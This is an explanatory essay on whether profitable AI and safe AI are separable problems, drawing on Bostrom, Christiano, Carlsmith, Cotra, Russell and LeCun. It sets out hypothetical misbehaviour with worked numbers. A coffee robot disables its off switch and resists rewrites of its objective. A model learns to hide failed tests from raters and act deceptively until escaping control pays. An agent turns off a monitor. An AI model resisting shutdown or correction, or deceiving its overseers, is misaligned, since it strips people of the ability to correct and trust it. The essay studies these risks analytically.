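# Can the problem of building valuable AI be separated from the problem of making it safe?

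## What does it mean to say that value and safety are separate problems?

AI companies sell systems that write software, answer customers, search documents and do office work. But an assistant with access to a company's servers can delete its records, a criminal can use a chatbot to draft malicious code, and some researchers fear that much more capable systems will one day act outside anyone's control. AI researchers have long disagreed about whether making a system worth paying for and making it unlikely to do such harm are two problems or one. The answer matters for deciding how far the market can be left to produce safe systems by itself. Much of the dispute arises because people mean different things by "value", "safety" and especially "separate".

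### The systems and the terms

Most of the systems in question are built on large language models, programs that learn patterns from enormous quantities of writing and then produce text, computer code and commands to other software. Developers train them in stages. The first is pre-training, in which developers feed a model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from a total of over 30 countries and international organisations. For text, the model mostly practises predicting the next piece of a passage. When a prediction is off, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections. The resulting base model has learned a lot about language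 and the world, but it continues text more readily than it answers questions. Developers change that in post-training, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare several answers to the same request, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the developer adjusts the language model until the second model gives its answers high scores. The score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developer wants, and a model can learn to give answers that raters prefer even when they are wrong. Finally, the developer adds other software around the model, such as a chat window or a filter that blocks harmful requests. If the system also has tools and the means to plan and act over many steps, it becomes an agent.

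Capability is what a system can do when someone directs it at a task, whether or not it usually does it. Alignment concerns what the system tries to do. Paul Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) gives a narrow and widely used definition, under which an AI is aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. In his example, an assistant goes to buy apples because it believes its operator likes them, when the operator really prefers oranges. The assistant has made a mistake but is still aligned, because the definition covers motives and not knowledge or skill. Learning more about fruit preferences would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned.

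On that definition alignment and usefulness are plainly different properties. On others they overlap. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) defines an aligned AI as helpful, honest and harmless, which puts usefulness inside alignment from the start. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, sort the field's usage into three ideals:

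- Task reliability: the system does what people want of it, and any shortfall from the most competent possible output counts as misalignment.
- Social judiciousness: the system's outputs, in the settings where people actually use it, do not create or worsen undesirable social trends.
- Takeover avoidance: a very capable system does not pursue harmful aims in the world, perhaps hiding them until nobody can interfere.

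Progress on one ideal can be a setback for another. Jha and colleagues give the example of hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods as fact. Reducing it makes a model more reliable and may cut the spread of misinformation, but a researcher worried about takeover may still object because it makes the model more competent without changing its aims. Someone who takes alignment to mean task reliability will find it obvious that alignment makes products better, and can argue for a long time with someone thinking of takeover before they notice that they mean different properties. For the dispute over separability, it is mostly enough to call a system aligned if it tries to do what its developers or users intend, as long as the speaker makes clear whose intentions count, since users and developers can want opposite things.

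Safety means a low chance that a system causes serious harm, including harm to people who never bought or used it. Bengio and colleagues also define safety by the likelihood of harm, whether from malicious misuse or malfunction, and define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. Safety differs from alignment. A system that faithfully carries out a fraudster's instructions is aligned with its user but unsafe for everybody else, while a badly aligned system may be quite safe if it runs on a sealed computer and controls nothing. Christiano deliberately leaves such confinement out of his definition.

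Economic value is the hardest of the terms to define because its meaning is part of the dispute. It can mean the seller's revenue, the benefit to buyers beyond the price they pay, or the net effect on everyone's welfare. OpenAI's charter, which Jha and colleagues quote, defines artificial general intelligence as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Each meaning of "valuable" would give a somewhat different list of jobs.

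The alignment tax is the extra money or time an aligned system takes, or the performance it loses, compared with an unaligned one. The tax matters because developers compete. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, warns that developers might not adopt a technique with a high tax, and claims that RLHF has a low one. The tax is negative where alignment improves performance.

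### Four senses of "separable"

Value and safety are separable in concept if a person can define each without mentioning the other. Revenue and the probability of a serious accident pass this test, because a person can estimate either one without knowing the other. The test fails if value means total welfare, because welfare includes harm to bystanders, so lowering the chance of harm also increases value. Even when value and safety pass the test, they may still be hard to separate in practice. For example, a car's top speed and its risk of killing a pedestrian are different quantities, but engine power affects both.

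The engineering claim is stronger. On this view, value and safety depend on different design choices, so one team can work on value without disturbing another team's work on safety.

A third claim is that a developer can make a system valuable now and safe later. This requires that the harm in the meantime be tolerable and that the developer still be able to change the system. In a debate quoted in *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, wrote that one would have to be "rather incompetent" not to have a way of adding terms to a system's objective after unforeseen bad behaviour. The essay replies that patching is sometimes fine for malfunctions but does not protect a system against an adversary. By the time the managers of an insecure government computer notice an intruder, the intruder is already inside and acting. So the third claim depends heavily on whether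 a flawed AI system behaves more like a faulty machine or more like that intruder, which is where LeCun and the essay disagree.

The last sense concerns incentives, since whoever pays for value need not pay for safety. A buyer pays for finished work, but if that work harms a stranger, neither buyer nor seller bears the loss unless a court, an insurer or a regulator makes them. Economists call a harm or benefit to people outside a sale an externality. Facts about the software alone can't settle whether value and safety are separable in this sense. Even if a firm needed the same component for both, it might spend too little on that component because the firm collects only the value.

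### The engineering sense made exact

Take every choice that a developer makes about a system: the size of the model, the training data, the tools it may use, the checks on its actions. Suppose the list divides into two groups, *a* and *b*, such that value depends only on the choices in *a* and risk only on the choices in *b*. Value is then a function V(*a*), risk is a function R(*b*), and the two problems are separable in engineering. Now let the developer want as much as possible of

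V(*a*) − λR(*b*),

where λ (lambda) is the weight that the developer puts on risk. The best *a* is whichever makes V largest. The best *b* is whichever makes R smallest, provided λ is above zero. Neither answer depends on how large λ is, so a fairly reckless developer and a very cautious one would build the same product, and nobody would have to argue about how much value to give up for safety. The same independence has a less comfortable side. A developer with λ at exactly zero has no reason to choose a good *b* at all, and no amount of work on value will reduce the risk by accident.

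The problems are entangled when some choice *c* affects both value and risk, so that value is V(*a*, *c*) and risk is R(*b*, *c*). If a change in *c* lowers both, the developer faces a trade-off, and the right decision depends on λ. If a change in *c* raises value and lowers risk, there is no conflict, because the greedy developer and the cautious one both want it.

Budgets complicate this a little. Even where V and R share no design choice, work on *b* requires salaries and computing time that could have gone into *a*, so it can cost money without reducing performance.

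A hypothetical coding assistant illustrates the trade-off. Customers send it 1,000 tasks a month and pay $5 for each one it completes. It runs commands on their computers. The developer is considering a permission filter, a program that blocks any command that would delete files or send data outside the customer's network. The filter would block many of the dangerous commands, but also some legitimate ones that customers' tasks require. Value here means the developer's revenue, and risk means the expected damage to everyone else.

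| | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed in a month | 800 | 740 |
| Revenue, V | $4,000 | $3,700 |
| Chance of a $100,000 accident in a month | 2% | 0.5% |
| Expected damage, R | $2,000 | $500 |
| V − R (developer counts all the damage) | $2,000 | $3,200 |
| V − 0.1R (developer counts a tenth of it) | $3,800 | $3,650 |

The filter costs $300 in revenue, a tax of 7.5%, and removes $1,500 of expected damage. A developer gains by installing it only if λ, the share of the damage it counts, is above 300/1,500, or 0.2. A developer that counts only a tenth of the damage does better, by its own reckoning, with the more dangerous product. Building the filter is an engineering problem, but λ depends largely on incentives: liability law, reputation, and how much the people in charge care.

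Other choices about the same assistant come closer to affecting only value or only safety. Keeping the model's weights in a better-guarded data centre might reduce the chance of theft without any customer noticing. A more convenient editor plug-in might bring in customers and leave the danger of each command unchanged, although more customers also means more commands, and so more accidents in total. It is hard to measure either value or risk without counting how much the assistant is used. For a whole product, then, separability is a matter of degree, and it depends on how much of the value and how much of the risk come from choices that affect both.

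It can also change. If somebody writes a filter that can tell a legitimate deletion from a harmful one, the 60 lost tasks can be done again, value no longer depends on the filter, and the filter moves from *c* to *b*. A claim about engineering separability therefore applies to the techniques available at the time.

A measure that looks like safety work may affect only value. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* gives the analogy of a prison where staff assign prisoners maintenance work. Guards start watching one office block so they can reward good work and punish plotting there. The work improves, but the prisoners dig their escape tunnel in the next block instead. In the notation above, better observation has raised V and left R unchanged. The analogy is aimed at research that gives developers a partial view of what happens inside a model. It assumes that the prisoners want to escape, and a model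 with no comparable aim would have no plotting to move elsewhere.

### Carlsmith's conditions for solving the alignment problem

In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines the two goals separately. He is writing about superintelligent AI, meaning AI with vastly better than human cognitive abilities. "Safety" means avoiding a loss of control, in which AI systems seek power in ways that neither their users nor their designers intended and become the dominant actors on the planet. "Benefits" means access to the main good things that such AI could do for people, such as curing diseases or ending poverty. Solving the alignment problem requires both. It also requires that people have built superintelligent AI agents and have become able to draw out those agents' main beneficial capabilities safely, which Carlsmith calls elicitation.

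An outcome can meet some of these conditions and not others. Carlsmith classes a loss of control as failure, Safety without Benefits as "costly non-failure", which he would accept if necessary, and Safety with Benefits as victory. People *avoid* the problem if they never build superintelligent agents. They *handle* it if they build the agents and keep control but cannot safely draw out their main capabilities, perhaps because they can trust the agents only with mathematical research. Carlsmith thinks the world had Safety without Benefits at the time of writing but still faced the threat.

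Elicitation, or getting a system to use its capabilities, directly affects the system's value, because a capability that nobody can draw out is worth little to a buyer. *What is it to solve the alignment problem? (Notes)* separates what a system is capable of from what its owners can get it to do. For example, a system might be capable of helping with alignment research while its owners have no way to make it help.

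Benefits and Safety are distinct conditions, but that doesn't make them independent projects. For Carlsmith, the core of the alignment problem is that going for Benefits can lead to failure on Safety. He leaves room for an alignment tax, since Benefits requires only the main benefits. An AI that runs 10% slower in order to avoid takeover, an example from the earlier notes, could still qualify. How much tax a developer can bear depends on the competition, because a careful developer who falls too far behind a careless one may not prevent the loss of control. Benefits can also help with Safety. One of the benefits Carlsmith cares about most is safe, superintelligent help with making the next generation of systems safe, so some of the value might have to come before some of the safety.

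Carlsmith's terms correspond only loosely to what a company's financial accounts measure. He notes that his "safety" leaves out misuse, so a dictator whose AI general invades a neighbour on the dictator's orders has not lost control of it. Benefits, in his sense, require only that some humans *could* have the good things on offer, whether or not they choose to, and nobody has to sell anything. His argument gives good support to the claim that value and safety are separate concepts, but it does not settle whether a firm can grow rich on a system that it has not made safe.

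### The two theses

Defenders of separability hold that a developer can build an AI system that earns a great deal of money without making it safe. They think the work of making a system customers will pay for differs enough from the work of keeping a powerful system from causing a catastrophe that a firm can succeed at the first while neglecting the second. They conclude that the profit motive will not force anyone to do the safety work in time.

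Their opponents hold that nobody can separate the two problems once "economic value" is clearly defined. Customers pay for systems that do what they intend and do not cause expensive accidents, so serious safety problems make a system worth less to them. Anyone who counts value to society as a whole must also subtract the harm to bystanders.

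## Why do some hold that a profitable AI can be built without making it safe?

The case for separability starts from a claim about minds in general and ends with a claim about sales:

1. Intelligence can serve almost any goal.
2. Most goals give an agent a reason to keep power and avoid shutdown.
3. Buyers pay for behaviour they can see.
4. So a system can sell well while its goals remain unsafe.

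Different writers supplied these steps for different purposes, and the steps do not all support the same sense of "separable".

### Intelligence and goals

The claim about intelligence is usually called the orthogonality thesis, a name the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). According to the thesis, almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, which is a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A highly intelligent agent could use all of that skill to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He thinks a goal that simple would be easier to build into a machine than anything like human values.

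Bostrom gives several reasons why a sufficiently intelligent machine might keep counting sand even if that is pointless, or hurt people to get at the sand even if that is wrong. David Hume held that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire, and if he was right, a machine could know every moral truth and not act on it. Even if Hume was wrong, the machine might have a desire strong enough to override what it knew. Or it might plan superbly but lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp moral facts. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. Such a man may be irrational, but he can still be excellent at planning. Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version of the thesis, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals are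 physically possible as well as imaginable.

The orthogonality thesis supports separability in concept, because a full account of how able a system is leaves open what it is trying to do. It gives much less support to the engineering claim. Bostrom recognises in a footnote that the thesis is about logical possibility and does not imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligent agent a chosen goal, even after working out how to build the intelligence. That difficulty fits the separability argument, which needs safety work to remain after the capability work is done. But logical possibility is little guide to which goals real training tends to produce, and critics object that developers train goals and abilities together.

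### Reasons to avoid shutdown

Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence, is that certain intermediate aims help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. An agent whose goal lies in the future can usually do more to achieve it by surviving, even if the agent places no value on its own survival. It also has a reason to keep its present goal, because it would stop working toward that goal if it adopted a different one. Bostrom allows exceptions. An agent might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that trading partners who can inspect it will trust it.

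Instrumental convergence complicates the argument for separability. Bostrom expects more intelligent agents to be more likely to recognise instrumental reasons, such as the reason to protect their goals. If he is right, better planning, which customers pay for, also makes an agent more dangerous. Developers then cannot treat value and safety as strictly separate engineering problems, though they can still make a system valuable without making it safe. The thesis is also a reason not to make a system valuable now and safe later, since an agent with a reason to protect its goals has a reason to resist changes to them.

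Researchers dispute how much the instrumental convergence thesis predicts. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), distinguishes three increasingly strong claims that people often conflate: that power would help with many goals, that many intelligent agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad notes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Arguments for catastrophe need the third claim, and he finds that its leading defences do not establish it. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses decision theory to examine the thesis and finds some truth in it, but he argues that it may predict little, because one cannot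 always rank an agent's options by power without knowing something substantial about its goals. It predicts more for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

Few of today's commercial products are in that position, but the separability argument does not depend on an AI taking over the world. An agent that turns off a monitoring program because the program was slowing down a job has created a safety problem, even if its only goal is to finish the job.

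### What a buyer can see

The step about buyers resembles a claim in Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI, which Thorstad quotes. Carlsmith expects aligned and powerful agents to be much harder to build than misaligned ones that are "still superficially attractive to deploy". Buyers can see an agent's outputs but have to guess at its goals. In one experiment that Thorstad describes, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it came to pursue the keys as well as the chests. In environments with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. A customer who had watched the agent only in its original environment would not have seen the problem.

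Suppose a coding agent does something seriously harmful once in 100,000 tasks, at random, and a customer tries it on 1,000 tasks before signing a contract. The chance that the trial includes no harmful act is 0.99999^1000, or about 99%, so the customer will almost certainly offer the same price as for an agent that never causes harm. A longer trial would be more likely to reveal the problem, unless the harmful act depended on a condthat no trial contains, such as a real opportunity to copy the company's passwords.

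This step supports separability of incentives because a price cannot reflect a danger that neither buyer nor seller can detect. It also supports the claim about time, at least for the seller, who is paid before the fault appears. The step is weakest for faults that appear often and hurt the customer, since customers complain and talk to each other.

Together, the steps show that a system can be both profitable and unsafe. They do not show that ordinary commercial development is likely to produce such a system, which is what Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun mostly argued about.

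### The robot that fetches coffee

In 2019 LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published an opinion piece in *Scientific American* arguing that intelligence does not by itself produce a drive to dominate. LeCun's favourite example is the orangutan, which is clever but has no wish to rule anybody. In the long public exchange that followed on Facebook, Russell, a computer scientist who has argued for years that AI needs different foundations, answered with a toy problem. A robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. There is a small chance that a human will switch it off on the way, but the robot can prevent this by pressing a button that switches off the human. The best plan for getting the coffee includes pressing the button, and the robot needs no hatred, love of power or instinct for survival to choose it.

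Suppose the coffee is worth 1 to the robot, and *p* is the probability that the human switches the robot off before the coffee arrives. If the robot leaves the switch alone, its expected reward is 1 − *p*. If it disables the switch, it is certain to get 1, so disabling gains it *p*. If the designers subtract a penalty *c* (not the *c* of the previous section) for disabling the switch, the robot gets 1 − *c* for doing so, and the penalty deters it only if *c* is greater than *p*.

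| Chance of switch-off, *p* | Penalty, *c* | Leave the switch alone | Disable it | Better plan for the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.99 | 1.00 | Disable |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.99 | 0.995 | Disable |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.98 | Leave alone |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.98 | Disable |

The last row is worrying because the penalty fails just when the switch is needed. The designers chose a penalty that worked when the human rarely used the switch, but then the human became more inclined to use it, perhaps because the robot had started behaving oddly. A larger job also makes the penalty less effective. If the robot has 100 coffees to fetch and the human may switch it off before the first, disabling the switch gains it 100*p* coffees on average. When *p* is 0.01, that is 1 coffee, so a penalty of 0.02 won't deter it.

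LeCun first replied that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it no longer has a reason to preserve itself, and anyone can turn it off. He is right about a robot that has to fetch only one coffee, but a robot with a standing order always has a reason to stay on, because it has more coffee to deliver.

Zador questioned whether attacking the human would be the robot's best plan, since people may retaliate unless the robot is omnipotent. Suppose there is no penalty, but an attempt to disable the switch fails with probability *q*, and the humans then turn the robot off for good. The robot can expect 1 − *q* from trying. If *q* is 0.3 and *p* is 0.01, it can expect 0.70 from trying and 0.99 from leaving the switch alone, so it does better to leave it alone. But a more capable robot fails less often, and once *q* falls below *p*, it does better to try. This protection therefore disappears as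 the robot improves. Zador also suggested that an omnipotent robot could protect its off switch without killing anyone, for example with a force field. Russell replied that a robot nobody can ever switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid.

### LeCun's safeguards and the turbojet

LeCun did not dispute the calculations, but he thought them relevant only in a fantasy world where people who can build a superintelligent machine are stupid enough to give it an objective with no safeguards. He compared the argument to a warning that cars without brakes will kill people, which is true and is why cars have brakes. He expected designers to put safeguard terms in the objective from the start and to keep the ability to add more later. If that failed, people could still physically attack the machine or build a second, specialised machine to stop it. He also thought machines would be much easier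 to govern than people, because an engineer can change a machine's objective directly, while society can shape human motives only through education and law.

A few years later, while he was chief AI scientist at Meta, LeCun compared the problem to aviation in an interview, TIME's *Yann LeCun*. He said nobody in 1960 would have built the first transatlantic jet and sent it over the ocean untested with a thousand people on board. Airliners became safe through decades of fine-tuning, and explaining how engineers made turbojets reliable would take a lot of difficult thermodynamics and mechanical engineering. He expects AI to become safe the same way, and he thinks work on making superintelligent systems safe has barely begun because nobody has a good design for one.

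There are two different claims about separability in this reply. In the design of the machine, safeguards are separate parts. A simplified version of the objective would be

total cost = cost of failing the task + *w*₁*G*₁ + *w*₂*G*₂ + …,

where each *G* measures how badly a plan violates one guardrail, each *w* is the weight on that guardrail, and the system picks the plan with the lowest total. An engineer can add a new *G* without rewriting the task. In the work of development, however, safety is inseparable from everything else. The people who make a jet engine powerful also run the tests that stop it from exploding, and no airline wants the power without the tests. LeCun therefore disagrees with the separability thesis where it matters most to a company, even though his machine has a separate slot for safety.

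A safety term can also be separate in the formula and still change everything the machine does. Suppose the coffee robot's designers raise the penalty for disabling the switch to 1,000, to be on the safe side. If crossing the kitchen carries a 0.2% chance of knocking the switch by accident, and the penalty applies to accidents too, the expected penalty is 2. The coffee is worth 1, so the robot stays where it is. The designers have to find a penalty high enough to protect the switch and low enough to allow the errand, or define "disabling" so that it excludes accidents without leaving a loophole for deliberate disabling.

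TIME's editors added a note to LeCun's turbojet comparison, pointing out that thousands of passengers died during the trial and error that made aviation safe. Airlines sold tickets before that process was finished, so aviation was valuable first and safe later, which is what defenders of separability say about AI. This was tolerable because engineers could study the wreckage after each crash and fix the next aircraft. The comparison supports LeCun's view if AI accidents can be corrected in the same way. In the 2019 exchange, Yoshua Bengio worried that they might not be, because more powerful agents are better at exploiting flaws in their objectives and do more damage as a result, which leaves less time to react. Bengio also suggested that LeCun and Zador might be content with a 99.9% chance of fixing the problem, while Russell was not.

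### Why the safeguard terms may be the hard part

Russell replied that nobody knows how to write the safeguard terms. He saw no hope of specifying the right objective in advance, and wanted machines that remain uncertain about what people want and leave alone anything whose value is unclear. The essay *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* finds the same gap in LeCun's proposed design, which calls for cost terms that act as guardrails but leaves open what these terms are and how the system would learn to adjust them. LeCun told TIME that the problem is easier than people think, because designing guardrails is somewhat like designing laws for people. That comparison is not entirely reassuring, since powerful companies find legal ways to do harm.

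Adding terms later has its own weakness, because the robot can gain by preventing changes to its objective. In the coffee problem, let *p* be the probability that somebody rewrites the robot's objective so that coffee no longer counts. By its old objective, the robot gains *p* by blocking the rewrite, just as it gained by disabling the switch. Bostrom makes this point about agents protecting their goals. LeCun can answer that engineers would penalise blocking the rewrite as well, but that penalty is another safeguard term that has to work the first time it is needed.

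The best real example in the exchange came from LeCun himself, who mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had more recently stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. He meant this as evidence that companies correct bad objectives, but Russell took it as evidence that they install them in the first place, in a system that reaches billions of people. Both readings seem right, since the company could change its objective but had also built an enormous business on one it later dropped. That business counts against the view that commercial success requires getting the objective right. Another participant, Richard Mallah, drew the general lesson that there are strong pressures to make money from AI before it is sufficiently safe.

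### What LeCun says now

LeCun has since left Meta and founded a company, AMI Labs. The News' *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* quotes its stated aim of building systems that can reason and plan and are "controllable and safe". Listing safety as a product feature is consistent with LeCun's view that nobody wants an engine that explodes.

LeCun's fullest recent statement is an interview in the journal *Daedalus*, LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, which is mostly about science. He has no doubt that machines will eventually match people in every domain, though he thinks this requires new ideas and not just larger language models. He expects AI to remain a tool for a long time, like a staff of diligent research assistants. Even if the assistants are better scientists than their employers, he says, "we will still be their boss", because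 people use these tools for their own ends. But this only describes what users intend. The owner of Russell's robot also intends to stay in charge of it, and whether he can depends on the robot's objective.

LeCun also says in the interview that developers can fine-tune a language model on common questions, but that there is always a long tail of questions outside the training set, to which the model may respond with nonsense. He means this as a criticism of how well language models work, but the same ought to be true of dangerous requests. Yet according to a Korean news report by 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, he said in Seoul in October 2026 that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, and that with proper standards AI development is safer than building jets. He may mean that fine-tuning is good enough for models he considers too limited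 to threaten anybody. But if the long tail is as long as he says, it is hard to see how fine-tuning could be good enough for a capable model.

LeCun also applies the engineer's view to recent events. In an interview with Forlini (2026), published as *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he called the year's incidents with runaway agents "totally preventable" and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain the agents. If he is right, ordinary engineering would have prevented the incidents, and companies with very valuable agents neglected it. This fits the separability thesis better than his own view that safety comes with normal development.

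### Cotra's argument about human raters

Nobody writes a modern language model's objective by hand, so both the coffee robot and LeCun's safeguard terms can seem remote from what companies sell. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, gave an argument closer to commercial practice in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022). She imagines a company that uses human feedback to train a very capable model on many kinds of work. The company sincerely tries to make the model safe by having raters mark down whatever looks harmful or dishonest to them. The resulting model is useful and well behaved from day to day, which is what the company needs to sell it.

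But RLHF can reward false answers that please raters. A model that understands people and its own situation well could learn a general policy of doing whatever scores highest, which means being honest where raters can check and deceptive where they can't. Its behaviour would look good until it could gain more by escaping human control. Cotra's claim applies only if developers rely on this kind of training and take no measures aimed specifically at the problem.

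Suppose a model has written a program that fails one of its tests. Raters give the model 0.6 if it admits the failure. If it hides the failure, they give it 0.9 when they miss it and 0 when they catch it. If raters catch a fraction *d* of hidden failures, hiding scores an average of 0.9(1 − *d*), which is more than 0.6 when *d* is below one third. At a detection rate of 20%, hiding scores an average of 0.72, so the raters are teaching the model to hide failures. The company can fix this by raising the detection rate. It has a good commercial reason to do so for failures that customers would notice, but much less reason for failures that customers would also miss.

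Here, LeCun's proposal to add safeguard terms means adding more ratings. That helps with any deception the raters can recognise, but the new ratings reflect the raters' errors.

Thorstad accepts that training may misdirect a system's goals to some degree and that the fault may escape detection. Those two claims provide most of the case that a commercially successful model could be deceptive, but he doubts that the fault would become catastrophic. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he calls far from the best, to imagine itself as a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would consider giving tumours to every living human to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Thorstad concludes that language models are much less prone to take a badly stated goal literally than the simple game-playing agents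 in the standard examples.

That is a fair point against the worry that a machine will wreck the world by misunderstanding an instruction. It does little to answer Cotra, who imagines a model that understands morality and has learned to give the answers raters like. That model would also refuse the tumour plan, in much the same words, so we can't tell from the refusal which kind of model we have. Better evidence would come from what models do when they have something to gain and see no sign that anyone is checking.

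Thorstad also observes that no known case of a goal going astray in training comes close to the degree that a takeover would require, and this point is harder to dismiss. The incidents of 2026 do not obviously change it, since on LeCun's account the agents were doing exactly what people had asked. If Tarsney is right that the pull of power best predicts the behavior of agents within reach of near-absolute power, it applies much more to the end of Cotra's story than to a model that handles refunds. Cotra's argument therefore gives much stronger reason to expect profitable models that sometimes deceive people than to expect a takeover.

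## Why do others hold that an AI must be aligned to be worth much?

Cotra's imagined company has done a lot of alignment work before it has anything to sell. Its model answers the customer's question, sticks to the job and admits the mistakes that raters can catch. Opponents of separability hold that without such work, a machine could have remarkable abilities and still be worth little, because nobody could get it to use them for the customer's purposes. Even Russell, who doubts LeCun's safeguards, has cited the strong economic incentives to build systems that defer to people and learn what they want as a reason for optimism.

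### The steering problem

Paul Christiano's *The Steering Problem*, abridged from a 2014 document, supposes that AI research has already succeeded. Programmers have a black box with all the cognitive abilities of a particular human, Hugh, and can use it without knowing how it works inside. The steering problem is to use the box to write a program as useful as a well-motivated Hugh, one who wants the user's project to succeed.

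Christiano calls a box that answers questions Hugh-level if its judgments are never predictably worse than Hugh's. A box that acts in the world to earn rewards is Hugh-level if it can be expected to do as well as Hugh would from the same starting point. He calls a program more useful than Hugh for a task if people can efficiently convert every project that would employ Hugh for that task into one that uses the program, without much more time, computation or human labour and without significant extra side effects.

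His example is a capable AI that has to run an academic conference. The organisers could try to write down exactly what makes a conference good, but their requirements are too many and too varied. They could have the AI imitate successful organisers, but then it would never do better than they do. Or they could tell it to maximise the participants' satisfaction, which they would have to measure with a survey. A thorough survey would make the conference much more expensive, and a quick one would lead the AI to design the conference to score well on that survey. A human organiser who cares how the conference goes doesn't need a full specification, a model to imitate or a score to maximise.

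Much of the value of a reliable AI comes from saving the cost of checking its work. Suppose a law firm uses an AI to summarise contracts. A correct summary is worth $100 to the firm, and a wrong one that nobody catches costs it $1,900. If the AI gets 5% of summaries wrong, an unchecked summary is worth 0.95 × $100 − 0.05 × $1,900 on average, which is zero. If the firm pays a lawyer $60 to check and correct each summary, the value rises to $40. A system that the firm could rely on without checking would be worth $100. The firm would therefore pay up to $60 more per summary for the reliable system, a large premium but no more than the cost of checking. When checking is cheap, this premium is small and people will still buy an unreliable system.

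Christiano thinks even an unsteered machine that merely predicted well would be extraordinarily useful. He also thinks programmers with Hugh-level boxes could probably build autonomous corporations that were very good at maximising growth, since growth is easy to define. Such corporations would earn a lot of money without being safe. They might displace their conventional competitors, pay people to protect them and campaign to change policy, and they could be impossible to uproot even after they had stopped serving anyone's interests. The steering problem therefore supports the claim that alignment adds a great deal of value on tasks whose goals nobody can write down, but there may still be a fortune to be made without it on tasks with a measurable goal.

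The thought experiment also clearly separates capability from alignment. One team could build the box while another worked out how to steer it, and Christiano recommends starting on the steering before anyone has the box. But neither team could produce the full value alone. One can therefore accept that capability and alignment are different engineering problems and still deny that creating value is a separate problem from alignment.

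### GPT-3 and the bottleneck

GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, was a rough counterpart to the thought experiment. This base model could do many tasks, but often only after the user had found a suitable prompt, the text for the model to continue. The alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that year that alignment would become the bottleneck on getting value from such models. He thought ability was still the tighter limit, but developers had a clear way to raise ability, by using bigger models and more data. They had no similarly clear way to get a model to attempt the task that a user had in mind.

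Wentworth took GPT-3's capability to be how well its text matched what people would realistically write. He treated its alignment as mainly a question of whether human writing that began with the user's prompt would be likely to contain what the user wanted. Suppose a user types an English sentence and asks for a French translation, and the model responds with a second English sentence to translate, as a school worksheet might. A model that predicted human writing perfectly could do the same, so a better predictor wouldn't help. A better predictor would help if the model began a translation but got the verb wrong. In the discussion of his argument, Wentworth turned this into a test, saying that a failure was never an alignment failure if a system with better general predictive power would fix it.

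One commenter, John Maxwell, worried that "alignment" was becoming a name for any difference between the current system and the ideal one. He imagined a program that sorts words into things people like and things they dislike, and does badly only because it represents words crudely. He suspected that some people would call that an alignment failure too. He also pointed out that giving a model examples of what you want is elementary machine learning, and he thought OpenAI could likely solve the problem with a few months of dedicated work on its interface.

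Wentworth's test can classify the word-sorting program, since a better representation of words would fix it. Other cases are harder. When a user adds three worked examples to a prompt and the answer improves, the examples may have shown the model which task she meant, or they may have helped it work out how to do the task. She can't tell which from the answer, and she doesn't need to know to decide what the product is worth. This is one reason commercial experience is weaker evidence about alignment than it seems.

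Wentworth expected the bottleneck to tighten as models learned things that people don't know, because a system that imitates human writing will also imitate human ignorance. Maxwell suggested avoiding this with a prompt that looks like a university press release announcing a discovery. But a perfect imitation would include the exaggerations found in real press releases. This is an example of Wentworth's main complaint, that developers can specify a request completely in their data and still be asking for a proxy for what they want.

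Later events support both Wentworth and Maxwell. In January 2022, Fortune (2022) reported that OpenAI already had an alignment problem with its sole commercial product, paid access to GPT-3. Wentworth had been right that direction limited the product's value. OpenAI addressed the problem by training InstructGPT with RLHF, which took longer than a few months but was the sort of ordinary engineering Maxwell had in mind.

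### Acquiring abilities and goals together

The argument about prompts assumes that a model has its abilities before anyone directs them. Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned this in an interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). The classic arguments, especially Bostrom's, describe a finished intelligence, a brain in a box, that still needs a goal. Garfinkel objects that the work that makes a system more able usually also shapes what it does with its abilities, so developers tend to make progress on both together.

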